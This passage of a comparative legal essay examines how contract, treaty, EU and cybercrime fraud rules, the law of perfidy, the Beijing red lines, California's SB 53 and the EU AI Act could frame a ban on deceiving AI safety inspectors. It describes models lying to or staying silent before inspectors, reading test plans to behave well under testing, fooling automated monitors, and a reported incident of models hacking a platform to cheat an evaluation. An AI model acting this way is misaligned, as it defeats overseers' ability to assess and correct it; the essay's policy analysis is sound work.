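Judges can also consider other circumstances. PECL's commentary, which Giliker quotes in *Unifying European Contract Law*, treats silence as incompatible with good faith unless there is a good reason for it. The UNIDROIT article has no list, so a court applying it would have to work out what commercial standards require. That could be a problem in a young industry. If most AI companies told inspectors very little, a company that did the same could claim to have met the standard.

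Three of the four factors favour disclosure in an AI inspection. The developer is the expert, the inspector may have only a few weeks with the model, and a dangerous capability is what the inspector wants to know about.

The cost factor is different because it protects people who have paid to find something out. Beale's *Pre-contractual Obligations* (2008) discusses the Louvre's purchase of a painting that it knew might be by Nicolas Poussin, while the sellers believed that it could not be. A buyer who has to share that kind of knowledge has little reason to acquire it. In AI safety, though, this factor would give a developer that had spent millions on testing a better excuse for hiding the results than one that had spent nothing, so a treaty should leave it out.

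Beale also finds persuasive the argument that people should have to disclose what they know about their own side of the bargain, but not what they know about the other side's. This rule would avoid much of the difficulty. It would have let the Louvre stay silent about what it knew of the sellers' painting, but would require an AI developer to disclose what it knows about its own model.

### Similar results in thirteen countries

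The wording of codes may not show how far countries disagree, because judges can reach the same result through different doctrines. Sefton-Green's *Mistake, Fraud and Duties to Inform in European Contract Law* tested this by giving lawyers from thirteen European legal systems the same twelve hypothetical cases. The systems included those of England, Ireland and Scotland as well as France, Germany and other civil-law countries.

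In the fourth case, *Mr and Mrs Timeless v. Mr and Mrs Careless* (2005), a couple are about to buy a house, largely because of the quiet woods at the bottom of the garden. Just before the signing, the sellers learn that the local authority has opened the right of way through the woods to motor vehicles. They do not mention it because they want to complete the sale. The buyers move in and find the woods noisy.

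The Austrian contributors conclude that the buyers could annul the sale for fraud. The sellers must have acted unlawfully and with fraudulent intent, and this must have caused the buyers' mistake, whether the mistake was fundamental or concerned only their motive. The buyers would also have a strong claim under the French rule on deliberate silence. In England they would normally need more, such as an earlier statement by the sellers that the path was closed to cars, which the sellers would then have had to correct. Such a statement may well exist, because house buyers usually send sellers a list of questions. An English court could then reach the Austrian result without recognising a general duty to disclose.

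Sefton-Green found that the solutions were often similar even though the values behind the rules differed. But in *Comparative conclusions* (2005) she would not say without qualification that the thirteen systems share a common core, and the differences did not always follow the divide lawyers expected between common law and civil law. The project counted a rule as common if a majority of the systems had it. This is reasonable for a scholarly survey, but a treaty also has to work in the systems in the minority.

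Other comparative lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Martens sees "a great congruence of the practical results" on disclosure, although English and continental law appear far apart. Beale thinks the laws differ in substance where one party made a mistake that the other did not cause, and calls this probably the greatest difference that PECL's drafters met. The drafters had little trouble agreeing on how to treat deliberate lies, but their rule on silence was a compromise, closer to German law than to English or French law.

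### China, Russia and India

Trans-Lex lists the Chinese and Indian codes among the references for its version of the rule, although neither uses quite the same test for silence.

Article 148 of China's Civil Code lets a person ask a court or an arbitration institution to revoke an act they performed against their true intention because of the other party's fraud. The article does not define fraud. The Supreme People's Court defined it in article 21 of its 2022 interpretation of the Code's general part as intentionally giving false information, or intentionally concealing the truth while under a duty to disclose it, so that someone acts on a mistaken understanding.

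The reference to a duty was new, as the court's 1988 definition had covered intentional concealment without mentioning one. China has therefore moved in the opposite direction from France, where Parliament refused to make fraud by silence depend on the duty to inform in article 1112-1 of the Civil Code. Article 21 does not state where the duty comes from, but a judge could derive one from article 7 of the Chinese Code, which requires good faith in all civil activities. On this reading, the Chinese rule comes close to the PECL formula.

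Russia's rule is even closer to the shared principles. Under article 179 of the Russian Civil Code, a court can invalidate a transaction that a person entered into because of deceit. Since 2013 the article has expressly counted as deceit intentional silence about circumstances that a person should have reported under the good faith that commercial conditions required. This test combines PECL's good faith with something like UNIDROIT's commercial standards. In 2015 the Russian Supreme Court added that judges must establish the deceiver's intention and a causal link between the deceit and the victim's decision. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian article requires financial loss.

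The Indian Contract Act dates from 1872, when Britain ruled India, and it follows English ideas about silence. Section 17 defines fraud as any of several acts that a party commits to deceive the other or to induce them to contract. One is stating as fact something untrue that the speaker does not believe, which would normally include a speaker who does not care whether it is true. Another is the "active concealment" of a fact that the party knows.

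Mere silence is not fraud under section 17 unless the person has a duty to speak or the silence is "in itself, equivalent to speech". The Act's examples involve a seller who knows that his horse is unsound. He does not commit fraud by saying nothing at an auction, but he would have to tell the buyer if she were his daughter and had just come of age. His silence counts as a statement if the buyer tells him she will assume the horse is sound unless he denies it.

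Section 19 sets a further limit, which is the reverse of the French rule that protects careless victims. A victim who agreed because of fraudulent silence cannot cancel the agreement if they could have discovered the truth with ordinary diligence. This limit does not apply to active concealment. In one of the Act's examples, a man finds a vein of ore on someone else's land, hides it and buys the land cheaply, and the seller can cancel the sale.

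### Would judges read "good faith" alike?

Giliker objects to PECL because states can agree on the words "good faith" without agreeing on what they require. Of the four factors, special expertise and the importance of the information tend to favour the weaker party, while the other two reward efficiency and self-reliance. PECL gives them no weights, so a judge can emphasise whichever factors suit the national tradition. Giliker cites the French scholar Muriel Fabre-Magnan's warning that national judges will go on applying national norms.

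A broad request for openness may achieve little, as Sykes v Taylor-Rose, an English case that Giliker discusses, shows. A couple bought a house in 2000 without knowing that a previous owner had murdered a girl there and hidden parts of her body around the building. The sellers knew, but they answered no to a question on a standard form about whether there was any other information that they thought the buyer might have a right to know. The Court of Appeal held that they were not liable because they honestly believed their answer, even if they had no reasonable grounds for it. The buyers moved out, told potential purchasers about the murder, and sold the house for £75,000, about a quarter below its normal value.

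Beale answers the general objection by saying that the DCFR lists the factors because good faith is not well known in many legal systems. He helped to edit PECL and worked on the DCFR, so he is partly defending his own work. The DCFR also defines good faith and fair dealing as a standard of "honesty, openness and consideration for the interests of the other party".

This definition helps less than the list, since English and French judges could still disagree about how much openness a seller owes a buyer. The list at least makes them answer the same questions. Without the cost factor, the answers in an AI inspection mostly support the same conclusion, so the list's failure to specify how much each factor counts would rarely decide a case. It would matter more for borderline information, such as a weak result from an early version of the model.

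### The shared formula in the inspection example

Variant A is fraud under all six texts if the developer meant to mislead the inspector. This again assumes that the inspector's approval is a contract, that the developer knew about the dangerous capability, and that the developer is responsible for what its model told the inspector.

The texts differ on silence, in variant B. The table assumes that the developer kept quiet on purpose.

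| Text | When silence is fraud | Result in variant B |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDROIT Principles | Commercial standards of fair dealing required disclosure | Probably fraud, but industry practice could matter |
| PECL and DCFR | Good faith and fair dealing required disclosure, considering the listed factors | Fraud |
| China | The silent party had a duty to inform | Fraud if a statute or good faith creates the duty |
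| Russia | Good faith in commerce required disclosure | Probably fraud |
| India | There was a duty to speak, or the silence amounted to speech | Uncertain, and ordinary diligence by the inspector could defeat the claim |

An inspector could get a better result under the Indian code by doing what the buyer of the horse did. If a form said that the regulator will assume the model cannot break into networks unless the developer says otherwise, the developer's silence would count as a statement. The form would also strengthen the case under the other texts, because the developer could hardly deny knowing that the information was important.

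The result in variant D depends, as under French law, on whether an official or the software grants the approval.

The lie in Variant C did not lead to an approval, so the variant is not *dol* and is not fraud under any of the six texts. Treaty drafters could keep the formula's description of the false statement or silence, but require an intention to influence the inspector's decision instead of requiring that the deception succeed.

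## Treaties that already deal with fraud and deception

Shared contract principles are not binding unless someone adopts them, but governments have also agreed on wording for fraud and deception in binding treaties. These treaties cover the law of treaties, the European Union's (EU) budget, computer crime and war. In each field, negotiators started from differing national laws, as the drafters of an AI treaty would. Some treaties leave the key term undefined, and others describe the forbidden conduct without using any country's word for fraud.

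### Article 49 of the Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets general rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under article 49, if one state's "fraudulent conduct" has led another to conclude a treaty, the deceived state may invoke the fraud as invalidating its consent. The French title of the article is *Dol*. The Convention does not define fraud.

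The omission was deliberate. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, prepared the draft under a series of British lawyers. Hersch Lauterpacht referred only to a treaty "procured by fraud", while his successor, Gerald Fitzmaurice, copied national rules in some detail. Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, tried an approach between the two.

Waldock's article 7 defined two kinds of fraud. The first was making a false statement of fact to obtain a state's consent, either knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true. This is close to the English rule in *Derry v Peek*. The second was concealing or not disclosing a material fact for the same purpose. This counted as fraud only if one side had exclusive possession or control of the information and good faith required full disclosure in the circumstances.

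The model for the second kind was the duty of disclosure in insurance. Waldock imagined two states agreeing to share water resources while one kept quiet about an underground stream. A developer that knows of a hidden capability in its model is in a similar position.

Waldock could find no recorded case of a state trying to cancel a treaty because of fraud. The only incident in the textbooks concerned the Webster–Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which settled part of the border between the United States and Canada. The Americans had not disclosed a map that supported the British claim. Britain never alleged fraud, and Waldock doubted that the Americans had any duty to show the map, since the British could have found it themselves.

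The Commission dropped the detailed definition that same year. Its 1963 report mentions doubts about whether *dol* corresponds exactly to the English "fraud". Some members wanted to specify the conditions for fraud precisely, but the majority preferred to state the general idea and leave its scope to later practice and international tribunals.

Governments then commented on the draft, and *Fifth Report on the Law of Treaties* (Waldock, 1965) summarised their comments. Colombia wanted a precise and uniform definition of fraud because national meanings varied so much. Venezuela thought the Commission was wise not to attempt one. Thailand's delegation still saw the influence of English private law in the draft, and Peru's did not think the concept of fraud applied in international law. Britain doubted that the article was needed, and the United States feared it would create more problems than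 it solved. Both wanted an independent body to decide disputes about the article.

The final draft kept the open wording. The commentary on article 46 (later article 49) in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) explains that "fraud", *dol* and *dolo* are only the nearest available words in English, French and Spanish for a broad concept, which does not include all the details of their meanings in national law. The Commission also chose a less technical phrase, "fraudulent conduct", which it meant to include false statements, misrepresentations and "other deceitful proceedings".

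That list leaves out the second half of Waldock's definition. A French lawyer could reasonably read "deceitful proceedings" as including deliberate silence, while an English lawyer would probably first ask whether there was a duty to speak. The Commission wanted the words to mean the same thing in every language, but it did not settle whether they cover deliberate silence, the point on which national laws differ most.

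The Convention is clearer about careless victims. A state cannot use an ordinary error to get out of a treaty if it contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have alerted it. The article on fraud has no such exception, so careless states get much the same protection that French law gives careless buyers. The International Law Commission kept the two articles separate because fraud also destroys the trust between the parties. Like a contract induced by *dol*, the treaty is not automatically void, and the deceived state can choose to keep it.

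### How little practice there has been

The best-known modern dispute is only arguably about fraud. According to CDPP (2023), a document from Australia's federal prosecution service, Timor-Leste began an arbitration against Australia on 23 April 2013. Timor-Leste argued that a treaty on oil and gas revenue from the Timor Sea was invalid because Australia had spied on the Timorese side and so had not negotiated in good faith.

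The Conversation's *Australia and Timor Leste in The Hague* pointed out that the Vienna Convention's closed list of grounds for invalidity does not include bad faith in negotiations. Some lawyers have argued that Australia's spying was a deceitful proceeding under article 49. That argument is strained, because an eavesdropper learns the other side's secrets without telling it anything false. Timor-Leste might have done better under Waldock's version, since only Australia would have known about the surveillance and good faith might have required Australia to disclose it.

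The arbitrators never decided the point. In January 2017 the two governments announced that the treaty would end that April and that Timor-Leste would withdraw the case, as the South China Morning Post's *East Timor drops bugging claims against Australia* reported.

An AI model could also gain an advantage over its overseers by eavesdropping. For example, it might find the inspector's test plan on a shared server and use it to behave well during the tests. A ban that covered only false statements would not apply if the model never made one. Negotiators who wanted to cover such cases would need to mention interference with a test as well as deception.

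The Commission expected practice to clarify the term "fraudulent conduct" in article 49, but there has been hardly any, so its meaning is about as uncertain as it was in 1966. An AI treaty would probably produce many more disputes, because inspections happen far more often than treaty negotiations. But most of these disputes would go to national courts and regulators rather than international tribunals.

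The request for an independent judge also had limited success. Zemanek explains in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that the Convention gives the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction only over disputes about *jus cogens*, the few rules that states may never depart from. A state that alleges fraud can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding.

### Fraud against the EU budget

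EU governments wrote a much more detailed definition because they had money to protect. In 1986 exporters shipped Yugoslav maize from Greece to Belgium as Greek produce, avoiding the levy due on maize from outside the European Community. The European Commission concluded that Greek officials had helped and that Greece had failed to punish those responsible. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that member states must penalise fraud against the Community as seriously as similar fraud against themselves, but it could not make the twelve states define fraud the same way.

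The 1995 convention on protecting the Communities' financial interests tried to do that. Article 1 covers intentional acts and omissions of three kinds where public spending is concerned:

- using or presenting "false, incorrect or incomplete statements or documents", with the effect that someone wrongly obtains or keeps Community money;
- not disclosing information "in violation of a specific obligation", with the same effect;
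- spending money on something other than the purpose for which it was granted.

A parallel list covers people who wrongly reduce what they owe to the budget, such as customs duties. The definition does not mention error or belief. A prosecutor must connect the false document to the missing money but need not show that an official was fooled. This avoids the difficulty German prosecutors had with officials who never read the forms.

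Under the "specific obligation" wording, an applicant who keeps quiet commits fraud only if a regulation, a grant agreement or some other source required the information. French and English lawyers can both accept this because they need not agree on what good faith requires in general. However, in a ban on AI deception, this wording would let a developer hide a capability that nobody had thought to include, as would any list of required disclosures.

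Article 1 also allows courts to infer intention from "objective, factual circumstances". National judges already did this, as the French decisions on deliberate silence show, but a treaty provision prevents any state from requiring a confession.

The convention took seven years to enter into force because all fifteen member states at the time had to ratify it. In 2008 the Commission reviewed national laws and concluded that only a handful of states had implemented everything. Agreeing on a definition had not been enough to make national laws uniform, even among neighbours with a common court.

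### The 2017 directive and its implementation

In 2017 the EU replaced most of the convention with Directive 2017/1371, which binds every current member state except Denmark. A directive requires states to reach a result but lets them choose how to do so in national law. Article 3 keeps, with some changes, the formula of false statements, breach of a specific obligation and misuse of funds.

One change was a compromise on public procurement, where the EU buys goods or services. States may limit the offence there to people who seek an unlawful gain by causing the EU a loss. Governments with a narrow idea of fraud could therefore keep it for purchases, though not for grants. Another change covers people in large cross-border value added tax schemes who submit correct tax statements to hide that they are not paying. A treaty on AI would benefit from a similar rule, because a developer could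 assemble a misleading safety file entirely from accurate results.

Germany already had subsidy fraud in section 264 of its Criminal Code. In 1998 Parliament extended that section to the misuse of properly granted subsidies, and in 2019 it passed a short separate statute to cover the remaining gaps. Germany could therefore keep its ordinary crime of fraud, which requires an induced error and a loss, and meet the EU's requirements through other offences.

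Italian legislators did much the same. The traditional Italian crime of fraud, *truffa*, requires tricks that lead someone into error. In 2000 Parliament added article 316-ter to the Criminal Code, which covers people who wrongly obtain public funds by using false documents or omitting information they were required to give. The new offence carried a lower penalty, and lawyers argued about the boundary between it and *truffa*. In 2007 Italy's highest criminal court limited article 316-ter to cases such as a mere false statement or silence that does not lead the authority into error.

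These examples suggest that a treaty does not have to change a country's definition of fraud. A state can add a separate offence, and its courts will work out the boundary between the two. This takes time, and the result is not fully uniform, since the same false application might lead to different penalties in Germany and Italy.

Participating states had to have laws implementing the directive in place by July 2019. The European Commission reported in 2021 that all of them had notified it of their laws, but that many still needed to correct their definitions of the offences, their penalties or their rules on company liability. It then began infringement proceedings against many of them. The EU can do this because it has a permanent body that reads national laws and a court that can order changes. An AI treaty would need similar institutions, or at least a regular review in which states examine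 each other's legislation.

### Computer fraud in the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, drafted the first international treaty on computer crime, signed in Budapest in 2001. The treaty has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan. Article 8 requires the parties to punish anyone who causes another person "a loss of property" by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data, or by interfering with a computer system. The offender must act intentionally, without right, and with "fraudulent or dishonest intent" to obtain an economic benefit.

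Article 8 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which covers computer-related fraud, does not mention deception. Like section 263a of the German Criminal Code, it describes what someone does to the data or the machine, so no human has to hold a false belief. It lists four ways of manipulating data (input, alteration, deletion and suppression), and the drafters added interference with a system as a general category in case the list missed something.

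They did not try to harmonise the mental element to the same degree, even though standards of dishonesty can vary between countries. This has caused less trouble than it might in an AI treaty, because draining someone else's bank account is considered dishonest almost everywhere, while people do not yet have comparable intuitions about what a developer may leave out of a safety file.

### Deception in the UN Convention against Cybercrime

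The UN General Assembly adopted a second global treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) contains the full text. Article 13 repeats the two methods of fraud in the Budapest Convention, and paragraph (c) adds a third: deception through a computer system that makes people do something they "would not otherwise do", or not do something they otherwise would.

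On its own, that clause would describe a deceived AI inspector very well. But it is only one of three ways to commit an offence that the opening and closing words of the article define. To convict someone under paragraph (c), a prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. the person acted intentionally and without right;
2. the person deceived someone about facts through a computer system;
3. the deceived person did or omitted something as a result;
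4. this caused another person a loss of property;
5. the deceiver had a fraudulent or dishonest intent to gain money or other property.

The inspection example does not meet the fourth condition. The convention defines property broadly, to include intangible and virtual assets and documents that prove ownership of them, but an inspector who approves a dangerous model loses none of these. Deleting the fourth and fifth conditions would leave a short definition of deception that many governments already support, although it would still require the deception to succeed.

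Article 12, on forgery, does not require a loss. It covers people who input, alter, delete or suppress data so that the result is inauthentic, and who intend others to act on it "for legal purposes" as if it were authentic. States may also require an intent to defraud or a similar dishonest intent. The Budapest Convention has almost the same offence in article 7. According to its explanatory report, some countries treat a document as false if it misstates who issued it, while in others an untrue statement by the real author can be enough. The drafters made the first meaning the minimum and left states free to add the second.

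That technique would suit an AI treaty. The treaty could require every party to punish express false statements to inspectors, and let them punish deliberate silence more widely than it required. Companies would still face different rules in different countries, but every country would have to meet the same minimum.

### Signatures, ratifications and a possible protocol

The UN convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, but by 4 December 2026 only three countries had ratified it, though 96 had signed, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Australia, Canada, Britain and about two thirds of EU members have signed, while the United States has not. Russia first proposed the convention but planned to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Nobody can tell yet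 how national courts will apply article 13.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention and will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. China also suggests that companies providing technical support could be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia proposes a longer list of additions, including extremism, offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI.

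The Chinese offence would apply to people who use AI to mislead the public. It would not obviously apply to a model that misleads its own overseer, because privately answering an inspector's question is not really spreading information. The offence also shows why negotiators should avoid a general ban on AI falsehoods, which governments could use against journalists and political opponents. A rule limited to statements by developers and models to safety inspectors would be much harder to abuse in this way.

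Other governments have urged restraint. The EU wants evidence of a gap before states create offences, and Britain would ask both whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a gap. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. Anjum and Abdalla share these concerns and note that the convention's neutral wording can already apply to crimes committed with AI. A ban on deceiving inspectors would pass the British test more easily than most of the proposals, because article 13 does not cover deception that causes no loss of property.

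### Perfidy and permitted ruses

Armies deceive each other all the time, so the law of war has to distinguish permitted deception from forbidden deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy by inviting enemies to trust that the law of war entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that trust.

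The article gives examples, such as pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. It then permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A commander may therefore broadcast false orders to send the enemy to the wrong valley, but may not raise a white flag to lure enemy soldiers into the open and shoot them.

The difference depends on which kind of trust the deceiver exploits. If soldiers often faked surrender, their enemies would stop accepting real surrenders, and many people would die. Misinformation about troop movements does no such damage, because nobody is entitled to rely on it.

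Safety inspections depend on a similarly limited kind of trust. If some developers falsify test results, regulators will have to distrust the honest ones too. A treaty could ban deceiving overseers about specified matters, such as a model's capabilities and test results, and leave other deception alone. A model could still bluff in a card game, play a villain in a story or act as a fake customer in staff training. Inspectors often need to mislead models too, for example by presenting a staged situation as real, and a list of permitted ruses could explicitly allow this.

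Article 37 is a weaker precedent for banning deception regardless of its results. The full prohibition applies only if the perfidy leads to death, injury or capture, so a soldier who fakes surrender and then runs away has not violated it. The Protocol is stricter about one especially valuable symbol, the red cross emblem. Article 38 bans improper use of the emblem whether or not anyone is fooled or hurt.

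In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers rescued fifteen hostages, including the politician Íngrid Betancourt, without firing a shot. The government later admitted that one of the soldiers had worn a red cross emblem, and President Álvaro Uribe apologised to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The conflict was internal, so article 37 did not apply directly, but the separate rules on the emblem made its misuse wrongful even though the operation had saved lives. An AI treaty could similarly combine a general rule on deception with a strict ban on tampering with a few things, such as official test logs.

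Courts have rarely had to draw the line. In 1947 an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny and other German officers whose men had worn American uniforms behind the lines during the Battle of the Bulge. The court gave no reasons, but lawyers often read the case as distinguishing between wearing an enemy uniform to move around and fighting in one. The later Protocol restricts the use of enemy uniforms more tightly. Militaries apply these rules mostly through manuals and training, and an AI treaty might similarly depend more on developers' internal rules than on trials.

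Military lawyers have also considered whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses an attacker who kills an enemy commander by disguising malicious code as a message from a legitimate medical source and sending it to the commander's pacemaker. Most of the experts who prepared it thought this could be perfidy because the attacker had betrayed the computer system's confidence. A minority thought that only a human being's confidence can be betrayed. The same disagreement would arise over a false answer to an automated monitor.

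### The four precedents in the inspection example

As written, none of these rules applies to the inspection example. Article 49 covers only dealings between states, the EU texts cover only EU money, the cybercrime treaties require a loss of property, and the perfidy rule applies only in war. The table therefore rewords the rules to cover the approval of an AI model and removes the conditions about property, death, injury and capture. It again assumes that the developer knew about the dangerous capability and is responsible for what its model told the inspector.

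| Adapted rule | A: inspector believes the denial | B: silence, inspector never asks | C: inspector not fooled | D: answer goes to an automated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, article 49 | Yes | Unclear, though Waldock's draft would probably have covered it | No, the lie did not lead to an approval | Yes if an official relies on the monitor, otherwise unclear |
| EU directive, article 3 | Yes | Only if a specific rule required disclosure | Only as an attempt | Yes, if the answer leads to an approval |
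| UN convention, article 13(c) | Yes | Unclear, because "deception" is undefined | Only where national law punishes attempts | Only if a person acts on the result |
| Additional Protocol I, article 37 | Yes | Probably not, unless the developer had invited the inspector's trust | Yes, if inviting trust in order to betray it is enough | Disputed |

The EU formula covers variant D most clearly because it connects a false statement to an outcome, regardless of what anyone believed. Article 13(a) could also cover it if the model's false answer counted as an input of data, but national courts might disagree about whether an ordinary answer is the kind of manipulation the drafters had in mind.

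Variant B is difficult under every text except the EU's, but that text requires somebody to write the duty to disclose. Waldock's discarded clause would rely less on a list. Its test would be whether the developer alone had the information and whether good faith required full disclosure, and an inspector with a few weeks' access to a model could usually argue both points.

The forgery articles in the two cybercrime treaties might apply as written if the developer had altered the record of a test. Suppose the model answered during testing that it had the dangerous capability, and an engineer changed the answer in the log to a denial. If the engineer meant a regulator to rely on the log in deciding whether to approve the model, the false log would probably count as inauthentic data. But if the model gives a false answer and the log records it accurately, the log is authentic under the minimum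 definition.

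## Legal and policy texts that already address deception by AI

Negotiators wrote the existing fraud treaties with human deceivers in mind. Since 2024, scientists and legislators have drafted rules about deception by AI systems. Scientists meeting in Beijing proposed banning an ability to deceive, California requires companies to report certain deceptive incidents, and the European Union (EU) bans some deceptive systems from its market.

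### The Beijing red line

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines for AI systems. The first four cover copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly increasing its own power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth would rule out any system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but the statement binds no government.

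The words "able to" make the red line on deception a ban on a capability. A system that could fool its inspectors would cross it even if it never had. This makes sense because inspectors would not know about deception that succeeded. The red line on power-seeking instead prohibits actions, so a system that could gain power but never tried would comply. Under the statement, developers would have to show through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems stay within the red lines.

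The statement does not specify whether "able" covers what a model can do on instruction or only what it might do unprompted. On the first reading, many ordinary chatbots may already violate it, because almost any capable language model can produce a convincing lie if someone instructs it to. On the second, developers would have to prove that a model will never lie unprompted.

"Consistently" protects developers from a ban based on one fluke, though it sets no number, and an inspector may approve a model only once.

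The rest of the wording defines deception by its result. Like the German crime of *Betrug*, it requires a person to hold a false belief, but it does not matter how the model produces that belief. A false answer, a deliberately failed test or a well-chosen silence would all count, and silence would count without proof of a duty to speak. The wording also covers cases that involve no deception, because designers can misunderstand a model when its abilities are hard to find or when they read their test results carelessly. French law avoids this problem by requiring a lie, a scheme or a hidden fact as well as an error.

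The Beijing red line keeps two traditional elements of fraud. It requires an induced error, and it includes a kind of materiality because only misunderstandings about the four listed dangers count. It does not require a false statement, reliance, loss or any state of mind, and it does not specify who would be responsible for a violation. The red line is far too open-ended for a criminal offence, but a regulator could use it as a condition for approving a model once someone had devised a reliable test.

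### California's deception clause

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

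The law lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, deception, requires only a demonstrated increase in risk. German law treats subsidy fraud similarly.

The clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The law does not define these techniques. A false answer or a deliberately failed test would presumably qualify, but silence about a subject that nobody raised is hard to call a technique.

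The clause covers only deception that targets the developer. It would not cover a model that lied only to a state inspector or an outside testing company, unless the lie also undermined the developer's own controls. American laws against defrauding the government, by contrast, protect officials but generally not a developer's staff.

"To subvert" seems to require a purpose, which in a fraud trial would mean proving intention. The phrase could also be read functionally, so that the deception need only work against a control. On either reading, the model need not succeed, and no human has to believe anything. Since software can do the monitoring, a false answer to an automated monitor fits the clause well.

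The clause excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build artificial situations to test whether a model will deceive them, and a company that had to report every deception it found this way might stop looking. But if a model lies during a test of its hacking skills, the exclusion should not apply, because the testers were trying to elicit hacking. A company could still argue afterwards that it had designed the test to reveal deception too. Treaty drafters who copied the exclusion could close this loophole by requiring developers to record the purpose of each evaluation before running it.

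Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The law sets no baseline for "increased", so a company that had already rated its model as very dangerous could argue that the deception added little risk.

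The clause therefore keeps fraud's requirements of deceptive conduct, a strict form of materiality and, arguably, a purpose, but not those of induced error, reliance or loss.

A developer breaks the law if it discovers that its model deceived it and does not report this, but the deception itself is not a violation. The company therefore has less reason to hide an incident than if it were fined for the deception. The rule cannot help with deception that goes undetected, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers it.

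### California's rule on developers' own statements

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This prohibition is much closer to an ordinary fraud rule than the deception clause is, and in some ways more useful for protecting regulators. It applies even if nobody believes the statement, acts on it or loses money.

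The rule in SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest belief was enough in *Derry v Peek*, but under SB 53 it must also be reasonable. A developer would have trouble meeting that standard if it had run no tests before assuring an inspector that its model could not break into networks.

The rule does not prohibit silence in general, although "misleading" would naturally include half-truths. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

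### Incidents since the law took effect

No report under the deception clause appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 2027, but they will be anonymised and will combine information about all the incidents it has reviewed.

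The best-known test of the law's limits began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. KQED reported that the attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

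At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the hack had triggered any of the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

A lawyer could dispute whether the incident meets nearly every part of California's clause, although a model that steals the answers to a test does, in the everyday sense, deceive whoever relies on its score. The models attacked another company's servers, and breaking into a server is not obviously a deceptive technique. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, so it might say it had meant to elicit hacking, though surely not of a real company. Someone would also have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

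OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Each of the three states has its own definition of a critical safety incident, so the same deception could in principle be reportable in one state and not in another.

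### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The EU's ban on deceptive AI has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort a person's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

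The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulation and deception. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if no one intended them to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. They apply the word "purposefully" only to manipulation, but a court could apply it to deception too. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how the law is interpreted.

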